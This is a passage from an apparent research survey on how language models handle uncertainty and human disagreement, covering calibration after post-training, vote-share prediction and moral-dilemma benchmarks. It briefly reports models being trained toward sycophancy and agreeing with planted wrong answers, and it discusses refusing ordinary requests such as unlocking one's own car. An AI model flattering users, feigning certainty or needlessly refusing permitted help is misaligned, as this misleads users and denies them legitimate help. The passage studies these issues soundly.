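A model can also abstain from answering, usually when its confidence falls below a threshold. This fails if the model is overconfident on contested items. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) adds a second model that estimates how a crowd would vote, and abstains if the main model's probabilities are too far from that estimate. If the main model gives a 95% probability that the editor's message is rude, and the estimated vote is 60% for rude, the distance is 0.35 and the system may abstain.

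Under this rule, the main model would still answer "rude" if it also gave that label a 60% probability, because it would match the crowd exactly. The best versions therefore also treat the main model's uncertainty as a reason to abstain.

For sentence inference, the researchers trained the crowd model on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, and tested the system on 312 other items. At a threshold where 80% of its answers were correct, the best version overall answered 76% of the test items, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence rule. At 90% accuracy, it answered 36%, compared with 8% for the ordinary rule. The test set was small, and the researchers compared several versions on it, so a new test might show a smaller advantage.

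The results for hate speech were mixed. No dataset had enough votes per post, so Khurana and colleagues modelled 24 individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. On posts from the datasets used to train the main model, the system did about as well as the confidence rule. It did better on three unfamiliar datasets, though for each one the researchers reported the group of annotators that gave the best results.

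They had first tried training the main model on soft labels, mostly from three to five annotators, hoping to make it less confident on contested posts. Its confidence changed little. This may be partly because they made the labels by passing the votes through a softmax function instead of using the vote shares directly. Applied to raw counts, softmax turns a four-to-one split into about 95% instead of 80%.

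All of these tests scored answers against a single label, so they rewarded the system for skipping items whose label was hard to predict. This is useful for a content filter that can send difficult posts to a moderator. When someone asks an assistant about the editor's message, refusing to answer avoids false certainty but leaves out the two readings the assistant could have described.

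## Whether post-training removes uncertainty a model already had

People who blame the training objective think that a base model is often uncertain with good reason and that post-training removes this uncertainty. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model's confidence with that of the assistant built from it. Most of these comparisons use factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about the editor's message.

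Post-training could make a model overconfident but preserve the difference between clear and disputed cases, or it could erase that difference. Suppose a base model gives "rude" a probability of 95% for a string of obscenities and 60% for the editor's message. After post-training, the probabilities might be over 99.99% and 88%. The assistant would be overconfident, but it would still give a lower probability for the message people disagree about, and a temperature of 5 would restore the original figures. If both probabilities had risen to the same 99.99%, no temperature could recover the difference between them.

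### Early findings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that assistants trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 for every test largely fixed this, so the models must have kept most of the information about which answers were doubtful. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

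Researchers also often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite it as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these models may be well calibrated, but readers can't check this from the reports. Most later evidence comes from smaller open models that outsiders can test.

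### How a base model becomes calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its most likely answer a 70% probability. It could lower its cross-entropy loss by giving that answer slightly less probability on those questions, and pretraining should find such a simple improvement. This works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its possible answers to a question are distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they assume that pretraining finds the simple improvements.

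The researchers tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 50 times. They grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both mathematics and factual questions, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

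Base models also lost calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but they became underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, though it made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. The explanation predicts that calibration can fail here, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict that answer beforehand.

### Eleven pairs of models

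Two studies from 2026 provide figures from before and after post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 trivia questions to five pairs of models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
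|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trivia | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Trivia | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | Trivia | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
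| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | MMLU | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Calibration got worse in all eleven pairs. On the trivia questions, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence also rose, from 38 to 596 for Llama 3.1 and from 50 to 1,768 for the smaller Qwen3.

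The trivia figures overstate how much confidence changed, because accuracy also fell. If Llama 3.1's confidence had stayed the same while its accuracy dropped from 55.3% to 45.6%, it would still have been overconfident by about 10 points. Higher confidence accounts for roughly the other 16 points. Lower accuracy can't explain the MMLU results, since every post-trained model was more accurate there.

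Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which can rise just because the answer is longer. If a model gives a name a probability of 50% and answers with that single token, its measured confidence is 50%. If it puts the name in a sentence with four other tokens that each have a probability of 100%, its measured confidence is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%, though the probability of the name is still 50%.

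Both studies measured how much of the effect came from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. On MMLU, the models' error rose by 13 percentage points on average even without those markers, and using them added fewer than three more. On trivia, the format mattered more. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the extra errors made with near certainty to the change in the models' weights, but their counts support this less well than they claim. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of these extra errors for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. Without it, all three still made at least four times as many near-certain errors as their base models.

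### Whether the doubt is still there

A higher ECE doesn't show which kind of change has taken place. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with right-or-wrong rewards raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to over 98%, and the spread around the average shrank from about 8 points to 3. But confidence near 100% has little room to vary, so the spread would shrink even if the model still ranked its answers by confidence in the same order.

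AUROC is more informative here because it depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for post-trained ones, which is hardly better than guessing. They report these figures in a discussion of near-certain errors, so the loss may be smaller on ordinary questions.

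Damani and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. They trained a model with right-or-wrong rewards, then asked it to state its confidence. Its accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.37, which equals the gap between its accuracy and 100%. This suggests that it claimed to be certain almost every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, no better than chance, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities were nearly all too high, yet they still tended to be lower for wrong answers, so this training had hidden much of the model's uncertainty without removing it.

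The base model was no better than the trained model at stating its confidence. Its AUROC was 0.54, and its ECE was 0.53, which was worse than after training, partly because it was right only 40% of the time. A base model may therefore have good probabilities but be unable to report them.

An assistant's certainty also depends partly on whose answer it seems to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how they expressed confidence. Moving it into the user's message reduced the average expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 without changing the model.

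### Changing the objective

Another part of the third view is that the objective is to blame, whatever the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so this result fits the claim about objectives. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the two stages used different data as well as different objectives.

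Huang and colleagues kept the data the same but changed DPO so that it stopped rewarding a model once it preferred the chosen answer by a set margin. The margin was smaller where an earlier version of the model had been unsure. After one pass over the data, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.279 with this limit and 0.282 without it. After ten passes, it was 0.363 with the limit and 0.410 without it. Changing the objective helped, but calibration still got much worse with more training.

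They explain the harm with a proof that, when all the labels for a pair agree, ordinary DPO keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without limit. If the data included six votes for one answer and four for the other, training would settle on a finite preference. With a weak penalty, that preference could still be much stronger than the annotators' own, so recording their disagreement in the labels would reduce the problem but not solve it.

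A flawed reward does not always have a measurable effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a Qwen3 model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. Before training, the model had resisted the planted answers in two of three sampled prompts. A longer run might have had more effect.

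### Asking for confidence in words

An assistant can also state its confidence, which for some models is a better guide than their probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling. However, in the MMLU study, post-trained models were still worse calibrated than their base models, whether they stated a percentage or chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The models in that study had to rate all four options, including the wrong ones, which is a harder test than rating only their preferred answer.

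Rewards can directly discourage hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to avoid both hedged and emphatic wording. Raising assistants' temperature to the maximum did not bring hedging back, so a setting that repairs a model's probabilities may not make it express doubt in its answers.

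The strongest counter-evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who tested a reward for both correctness and honest confidence. On trivia, it reduced calibration error and gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared to 0.50 with a reward for correctness alone. On mathematics, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Post-training can therefore improve calibration if developers reward it.

Later work found problems with this kind of reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way still use only a few confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average confidence after such training was only 9.7% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, although the success rate was 39.1% lower. The same paper proposes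 sampling several of the base model's answers to each question before reinforcement learning, and using its success rate to set the confidence it should learn to state. This improved calibration with all five reward methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

### Predicting how people divide

All of these tests have an answer key, so they measure doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge. A base model's doubt about the editor's message may reflect disagreement between people, and post-training could plausibly remove that doubt too. But developers may train assistants to give one answer to factual questions and describe several views on matters of opinion, and trivia questions wouldn't reveal this difference. Good probabilities on trivia also don't show that a base model matches a panel of annotators, since the text it learned from was written by other people.

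Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, directly tested how well models predict disagreement among annotators. They compared RLHF models that answered immediately, RLHF models told to reason step by step, and models they class as RLVR models, which reason at length by default. They tested each of the three at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without five solved examples, and with two ways of giving the prediction, for 60 settings in all.

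One of the five datasets covered hate speech, one covered preferences between chatbot responses, and the other three covered whether GoEmotions comments expressed a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion, with one dataset for each. From each dataset, Ni and colleagues took 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least two annotators had dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

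They used two main measures. The first is the average distance between the share of annotators who chose a label and the share the model predicted. The second is the correlation, across items, between two variances:

variance = share × (1 − share)

The editor's message has a share of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. A model that predicts 0.9 is off by 0.3, and its variance of 0.09 wrongly indicates near-agreement. A model that predicts 0.4 has the right variance but favours the wrong label. This error shows up only in the distance between the predicted and actual shares, which is 0.2.

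On contested items, the RLVR models came closer to the annotators than the RLHF models in 18% of 50 comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models in 70% of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve the RLVR models on these items. On random items, the RLVR models did better than the RLHF models in 62% of comparisons on distance but only 40% on correlation.

The win rates don't show how large the differences were. The next table averages the distances on contested items over the five datasets and all model sizes:

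| Model type | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, step by step | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| RLVR | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the RLVR models were slightly better on average than RLHF models that answered directly. Their clearest disadvantage was against RLHF models that reasoned before answering, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem.

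None of these averages is good. On every contested item, the true share lay between a third and two-thirds, so always answering 50% would have given an error of at most 0.167. Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on thousands of real vote shares. One had an average distance of only 0.094 on contested chatbot preferences, but its correlation on random items from the same dataset was 0.003. It had probably learned to give a middling answer to everything. The distance on contested items therefore mainly tests whether a model avoids extreme predictions, and it needs to be read together with the correlation. On hate speech and emotions, the small models' correlations were well above zero, and on all three emotion questions the small models beat the best large model on both distance and correlation.

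To see why the RLVR models did worse, the researchers read 40 examples on which the largest RLVR model and its RLHF counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the RLVR model focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and programming teaches a model to look for the part of a question that has a definite answer.

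The choice of models makes this explanation hard to test. The four smaller "RLVR" models are distilled, meaning they learned by supervised training to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, the largest one. They may have picked up its behaviour without being trained on right-or-wrong rewards themselves. Ni and colleagues also didn't test base models, so their results compare two kinds of post-training but can't show whether either removed uncertainty a model already had.

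The way a model gave its prediction had a larger effect than the type of training. The win rates above come from models that stated what share of annotators would choose a label. In the alternative method, researchers asked the model for the most likely label ten times and counted its answers. Stating the share gave a smaller distance on contested items in 98% of comparisons. However, the two methods measure different things, because a model that is sure most people would call the editor's message rude should say "rude" all ten times, even if it expects a 60/40 split.

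### Training on one side of a disagreement

An assistant that gives one view by default might still be able to explain another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether post-training also weakens this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each end of six such values, they trained models to favour that end and then tested them on new questions.

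With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even in areas of life the training had not covered. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model made the models even worse at answering from the other side. This ability declined later when the models answered in their own words. Some could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

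The models had mostly lost the ability to recognise which answer belonged to the other side. Outright refusal to give that answer explained only a small share of the failures. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to match answers to descriptions of each side. This training restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

These experiments count against a strong version of the third view. Supervised fine-tuning had largely preserved calibration in Mistral 7B, but here it almost completely removed one side of a disagreement, because every label favoured the other. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided and say it isn't meant to represent the training of deployed assistants, which combines many goals.

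They also propose a different objective, in which developers set how often each view should appear in a model's answers and then maximise reward while keeping to those proportions. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value and brought the balance of views on another closer to the target. For the editor's message, the target could be the annotators' 60/40 split.

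## How models judge moral dilemmas on which people are split

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", a parent of two asks whether it is wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school when they could afford it. One reader might reply that family comes first, and another that the children come first. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made models one-sided about such questions. Other researchers have tested whether ordinary assistants already give one-sided answers to moral dilemmas without extra training.

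### Firm preferences in early assistants

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. It had 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offered two actions, and the researchers asked every question in six forms that varied the wording and the order of the actions.

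Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models had firm preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, typically choosing one action about 80% of the time. Four of the seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to prefer the same actions.

Scherrer and colleagues hypothesized that training on human preferences gave these models their firm views. One of the seven, Flan-T5-XL, counts against this, because Google fine-tuned it on collections of academic tasks, not on preferences.

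The other models' uncertainty is also hard to interpret. A model that always picks the first action listed will look evenly divided once the researchers average over both orders. The researchers also recorded 50% for any form of a question to which a model gave no usable answer. No panel voted on the ambiguous scenarios, so people might have split 50/50 on some and 80/20 on others.

### Comparing models with Reddit's verdicts

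In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and the verdicts in readers' replies. Because models might have seen similar posts in pretraining, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a plain account of the dilemma. They then asked the same model three times whether the new version seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. The version of the paper published in 2026 adds a check in which one group of people read the original posts and another read the rewritten dilemmas. The two groups' answers about the main facts agreed 86–92% of the time.

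Ten models judged each dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people had. The measure of mismatch was:

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|

The GPT models had an average gap of 0.25 and the Claude models 0.28. A "council" that drew its answers from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not help. The gap was small where people largely agreed and grew as they became more divided, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models near an even split. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only when consensus is high.

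### Why the gap grows with disagreement

Some of this growth follows from how the gap is calculated, just as a model with constant confidence has larger calibration errors on more divided items. If a model always gives the majority verdict, its gap is 1 minus the majority's share of the votes (the consensus). Such a model would therefore seem to get worse as people became more divided, even though it always matched the majority.

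Russo and colleagues sorted their dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, so it is easy to work out what simple strategies would score. The table assumes that consensus is spread evenly within each group and ignores chance variation:

| Consensus among people | Gap if the model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if the model always splits 50/50 | Gap if the model gives the majority verdict 75% of the time |
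|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The GPT models' overall score of 0.25 is what a model would get by always choosing the majority's answer, or by choosing at random on every dilemma. A model could halve that score by choosing the majority's answer 75% of the time, without distinguishing contested dilemmas from the rest.

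On dilemmas where people were split almost evenly, the GPT models had a gap of 0.34, compared with 0.45 for the always-majority strategy, so they did vary their answers. On a perfectly even split, a gap of 0.34 means giving one verdict 84% of the time. If the models' overall average gap was 0.25, they must have averaged about 0.23 on the remaining dilemmas, where the always-majority strategy scores 0.20. The GPT models therefore did better than that strategy on the most contested dilemmas and slightly worse on the clearer ones.

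Decisiveness explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the smallest gap a fully decisive model can achieve on these dilemmas is about 0.25. The ten models scored between 0.29 and 0.41 at that setting, so they must have sided with the minority on some dilemmas. Russo and colleagues report that the models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on contested dilemmas. In the 2025 version of the paper, 63% of comments cleared the person asking, but in the 2026 version, 63% blamed them. If the 2026 figure is right, defaulting to "acceptable" would fairly often have put the models in the minority.

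Models can be too sure about contested dilemmas, but in relationship advice they can also be too hesitant about clear cases, at least by the standards of forum commenters. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) examined posts where commenters urged someone to leave a partner and compared the models' advice with the top comment. The gap between them was 0.17 when at least half of the comments favoured leaving, and 0.34 when at least 80% did. The models stayed cautious even when commenters were nearly unanimous.

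### The reasons models give

People and models also explained their verdicts, and Russo and colleagues sorted the values in these explanations into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

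This comparison has an advantage over the one based on verdicts, because a decisive judge can still recognise many considerations. A model that always sides with the person who won't pay for graduate school could still mention the children, the brother's prospects and what the family expected. But one writer explaining the same verdict 32 times will probably use a narrower vocabulary than 32 strangers. Within individual dilemmas, people and models also differed less than the totals suggest. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over all the values, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

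*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models' verdicts and reasons with those of human annotators on questions of commonsense morality, duty and justice. The strongest models agreed closely with the majority labels but gave different kinds of reasons from the annotators.

Russo and colleagues tried to broaden the models' answers by changing only the prompt. For each answer, they drew a few values at random from those that people mention on similar topics, and told the model to judge by them. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on contested dilemmas. The models could evidently produce a wider range of verdicts without retraining. But the researchers took the values from comments on the same set of dilemmas they used for the test, which may have helped reduce the gap. The 0.05 is also surprisingly low, because even a model whose probabilities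 matched people's shares exactly would miss by about 0.07 on average on an evenly split dilemma, since 32 answers rarely divide 16 to 16.

### When a model has to pick a side

A model that predicts a divided vote can still give the same top-ranked answer every time, so its repeated verdicts don't show how close it predicts the vote will be.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found this kind of consistency across 25 models. They wrote 2,262 requests for advice about everyday situations, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action was better. For example, a manager whose team fears layoffs could admit to being afraid too or hide it. The models answered in their own words but were instructed to recommend only one action. When people split evenly, the share of answers recommending an action differed from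 the share of people preferring it by close to 0.5 for many models, the largest difference possible on such a question. On average, at least 91% of a model's answers to the same question recommended the same action.

Different models also tended to choose the same side. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models and found that, however divided people were, on average at least 83% of the answers favoured the same side. If the models had picked sides independently on evenly balanced questions, the figure would have been about 62%. A user who tries a second assistant will therefore often get the same advice, even when people are divided. When at least 80% of people agreed, some of the best models still recommended the other action 15–20% of the time. For instance, nine in ten people advised the manager to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

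A fairer test of doubt lets the model express it. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using pairs of patients who needed the same donated kidney but differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When people had to choose, 17.3% of their choices went against the majority for that pair. For the eight models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. This has the same weakness as the other comparisons between one model and a crowd, because one person who answered 60 times would probably be consistent too.

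Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin, which lets a respondent show indecision in a single answer. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference for a few models, but indecision remained rare. This rarity is better evidence that the models are too decisive than the gap in verdicts is, although a coin toss is an unusual way for an adviser to say that a choice is close.

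In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models could choose either of the two original actions, a compromise, or a new way of framing the problem. In dilemmas about giving advice, GPT-5 chose one of the new options 79.5% of the time when people did. The researchers take this as a sign that models and people agree most when both see a need for balance. But GPT-5 also chose a new option half the time when people preferred an original action. In a second set, the "Agent" dilemmas, it chose a new option 66.0% of the time when people did and 64.7% of the time when they didn't. There, GPT-5 seems to have favoured compromise in general, with almost no sign that it distinguished the dilemmas that called for one.

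### The same dilemma from another viewpoint

A model can give the same verdict every time it reads a given text, yet that verdict can depend heavily on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and had another model edit each one in different ways. Some edits changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language. Four models then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

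| Model | Verdicts that changed on repeating the same text | After trivial edits | After a change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Trivial edits changed about as many verdicts as asking again did, but changing the viewpoint altered nearly a quarter of verdicts. GPT-4.1 showed this most clearly, since it was almost perfectly consistent on identical text but changed its verdict more than four times as often when the viewpoint changed. Judging its certainty by asking the same question several times would therefore make its verdicts seem much more settled than they were.

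Some sensitivity to viewpoint may be reasonable, because a first-person account comes from an interested party and a reader may trust a third-person narrator more. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and found that all of them kept the central conflict, but the edits could still have removed clues about the narrator's attitude.

Across all the edits, models changed a verdict of "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time and "the other party is at fault" only 8.9% of the time. They also changed their verdicts more on dilemmas where their repeated answers to the original text had varied, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. This suggests that a model's answers contain some information about which dilemmas are close calls, though the researchers measured closeness by how much the models' answers varied, not by people's votes.

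The format of the question mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the dilemma, with no request for a verdict, 21.0% of the replies gave advice without blaming anyone in particular. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Much of the decisiveness in these studies may therefore come from asking the models for a decision. Many of the softer replies supported whoever was asking, so they are not necessarily a sign of better judgement.

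### Fine-tuning on people's judgements

If earlier training made assistants too decisive, fine-tuning might correct this. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, in a version of the task that allowed a coin flip. Each example had a hard label, one person's choice, but the dataset as a whole still recorded people's disagreement. The models never chose the coin before fine-tuning but chose it fairly often afterwards. The best model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, improved from 45.2% to 65.8% accuracy at predicting individual decisions. A small neural network trained only on these data reached 66.6%.

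However, the fine-tuned models often chose to flip a coin on different pairs than the person did. In more than 60% of the cases where the models chose the coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some of this was unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding. If everyone flipped a coin on a random 20% of pairs, a model that did the same would disagree with the person on about 80% of its coin flips. To find out whether a model has learned which choices are close, researchers would have to compare how often it flips a coin on each pair with how often many people do.

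Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, aimed more directly at vote shares. They fine-tuned three small models on two collections of moral judgements, one about which of two actions is less ethical and the other drawn from the same Reddit forum. They measured cross-entropy against people's judgements, so lower is better:

| Model | Pairs of actions, before | Pairs of actions, after | Reddit stories, before | Reddit stories, after |
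|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

All three models improved on both collections after fine-tuning. On pairs of actions, however, two of the three were still slightly worse than a model that always answered 50%, which would have a loss of 0.693, assuming natural logarithms. The models did better on the Reddit stories, and Llama 3 improved the most. On a second measure, which also accounts for how many people voted, losses on the stories fell by 24–32%. Fine-tuning probably removed some extreme answers, but on pairs of actions it taught the models little about how people divide.

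None of these evaluations shows that clear-cut labels caused the decisiveness. Most of them tested finished assistants that differ simultaneously in size, pretraining data, labels and training objective. The two fine-tuning studies changed the training, but neither compared a model trained on individual votes or vote shares with a copy trained on majority labels for the same dilemmas. The ETHICS experiment, which used only clear scenarios for training, had no comparison group either. The models could have learned false certainty from single labels, or the training objective could have removed their uncertainty. A prompt that requires a verdict could also produce much of the same pattern without either effect.

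### Whether a good adviser should match the crowd

It is not clear that a model should match these votes. As with the editor's message, giving different users different verdicts in proportion to the votes would help none of them. The forum's readers are also not a representative sample of any wider group, and a majority can be wrong. A thoughtful adviser might have good reasons to favour one side of a question that divides people evenly, and would score a gap of 0.5 for consistently doing so.

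Taubenfeld and colleagues describe their comparison as a diagnostic, not a target, and leave open what an assistant should do when people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people by arguing that a deployed model answers the same kind of question repeatedly. Their argument is convincing about the effect on society, because an assistant with a fixed view pushes millions of users in one direction, whereas a friend who always gives the same advice influences only a few people. But giving advice at random doesn't make it any better for the person who receives it.

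An adviser can take a side and still say that the question is contested, as in "You don't owe your brother this, though many people would say that family should help if they can afford it." The warning that people disagree is a claim about what others think, so researchers can check it against the votes even if nobody can settle the moral question. It also gives the user a reason to think further or ask someone else. The warning is useful only if it includes the opposing reason, so the narrow range of values in models' explanations may matter more than the gap in their verdicts.

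The adviser has to give such a warning more often, and more strongly, when people who understand the facts still disagree. A split vote alone does not justify one, because some people may have misread the story. A warning on every answer would be useless, because users could not tell a contested case, such as the brother's fees, from a clear one, such as stealing a child's sweets.

The main studies of verdicts could not measure whether a model acknowledges the other side of a dilemma, because Russo and colleagues asked for one of two labels and Taubenfeld and colleagues told models not to hedge. Russo and colleagues note that a user often sees only one reply, and they suggest a single answer that sets out several moral perspectives. A test of such answers would compare how often a model mentions a serious objection on contested dilemmas and on clear ones. It could also ask the model to estimate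 how people voted. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, such estimates matched people's judgements more closely than counts of the model's repeated answers did.

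## Requests whose right answer depends on context

People who know all the facts about the brother's graduate school may still disagree about who should pay. People disagree about many other requests only because a fact is missing. For example, someone asks an assistant, "How do I open a car door without the key?" Nearly everyone would agree that an owner who has locked the keys inside should get help and a thief should not, but an annotator who sees only the question has to guess who wrote it.

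Suppose 90% of the people who send this sentence are owners and 10% are thieves. The label "answer" is wrong for 10% of them, and "refuse" is wrong for 90%. A soft label of 0.9 doesn't help, because an assistant that answered at random nine times out of ten would turn away a tenth of the owners and help nine-tenths of the thieves, making it wrong 18% of the time. The text is the same in every case, so no label on the text alone can be right for everyone. Always answering does less harm overall than always refusing, unless helping a thief is more than nine times as harmful as turning away an owner.

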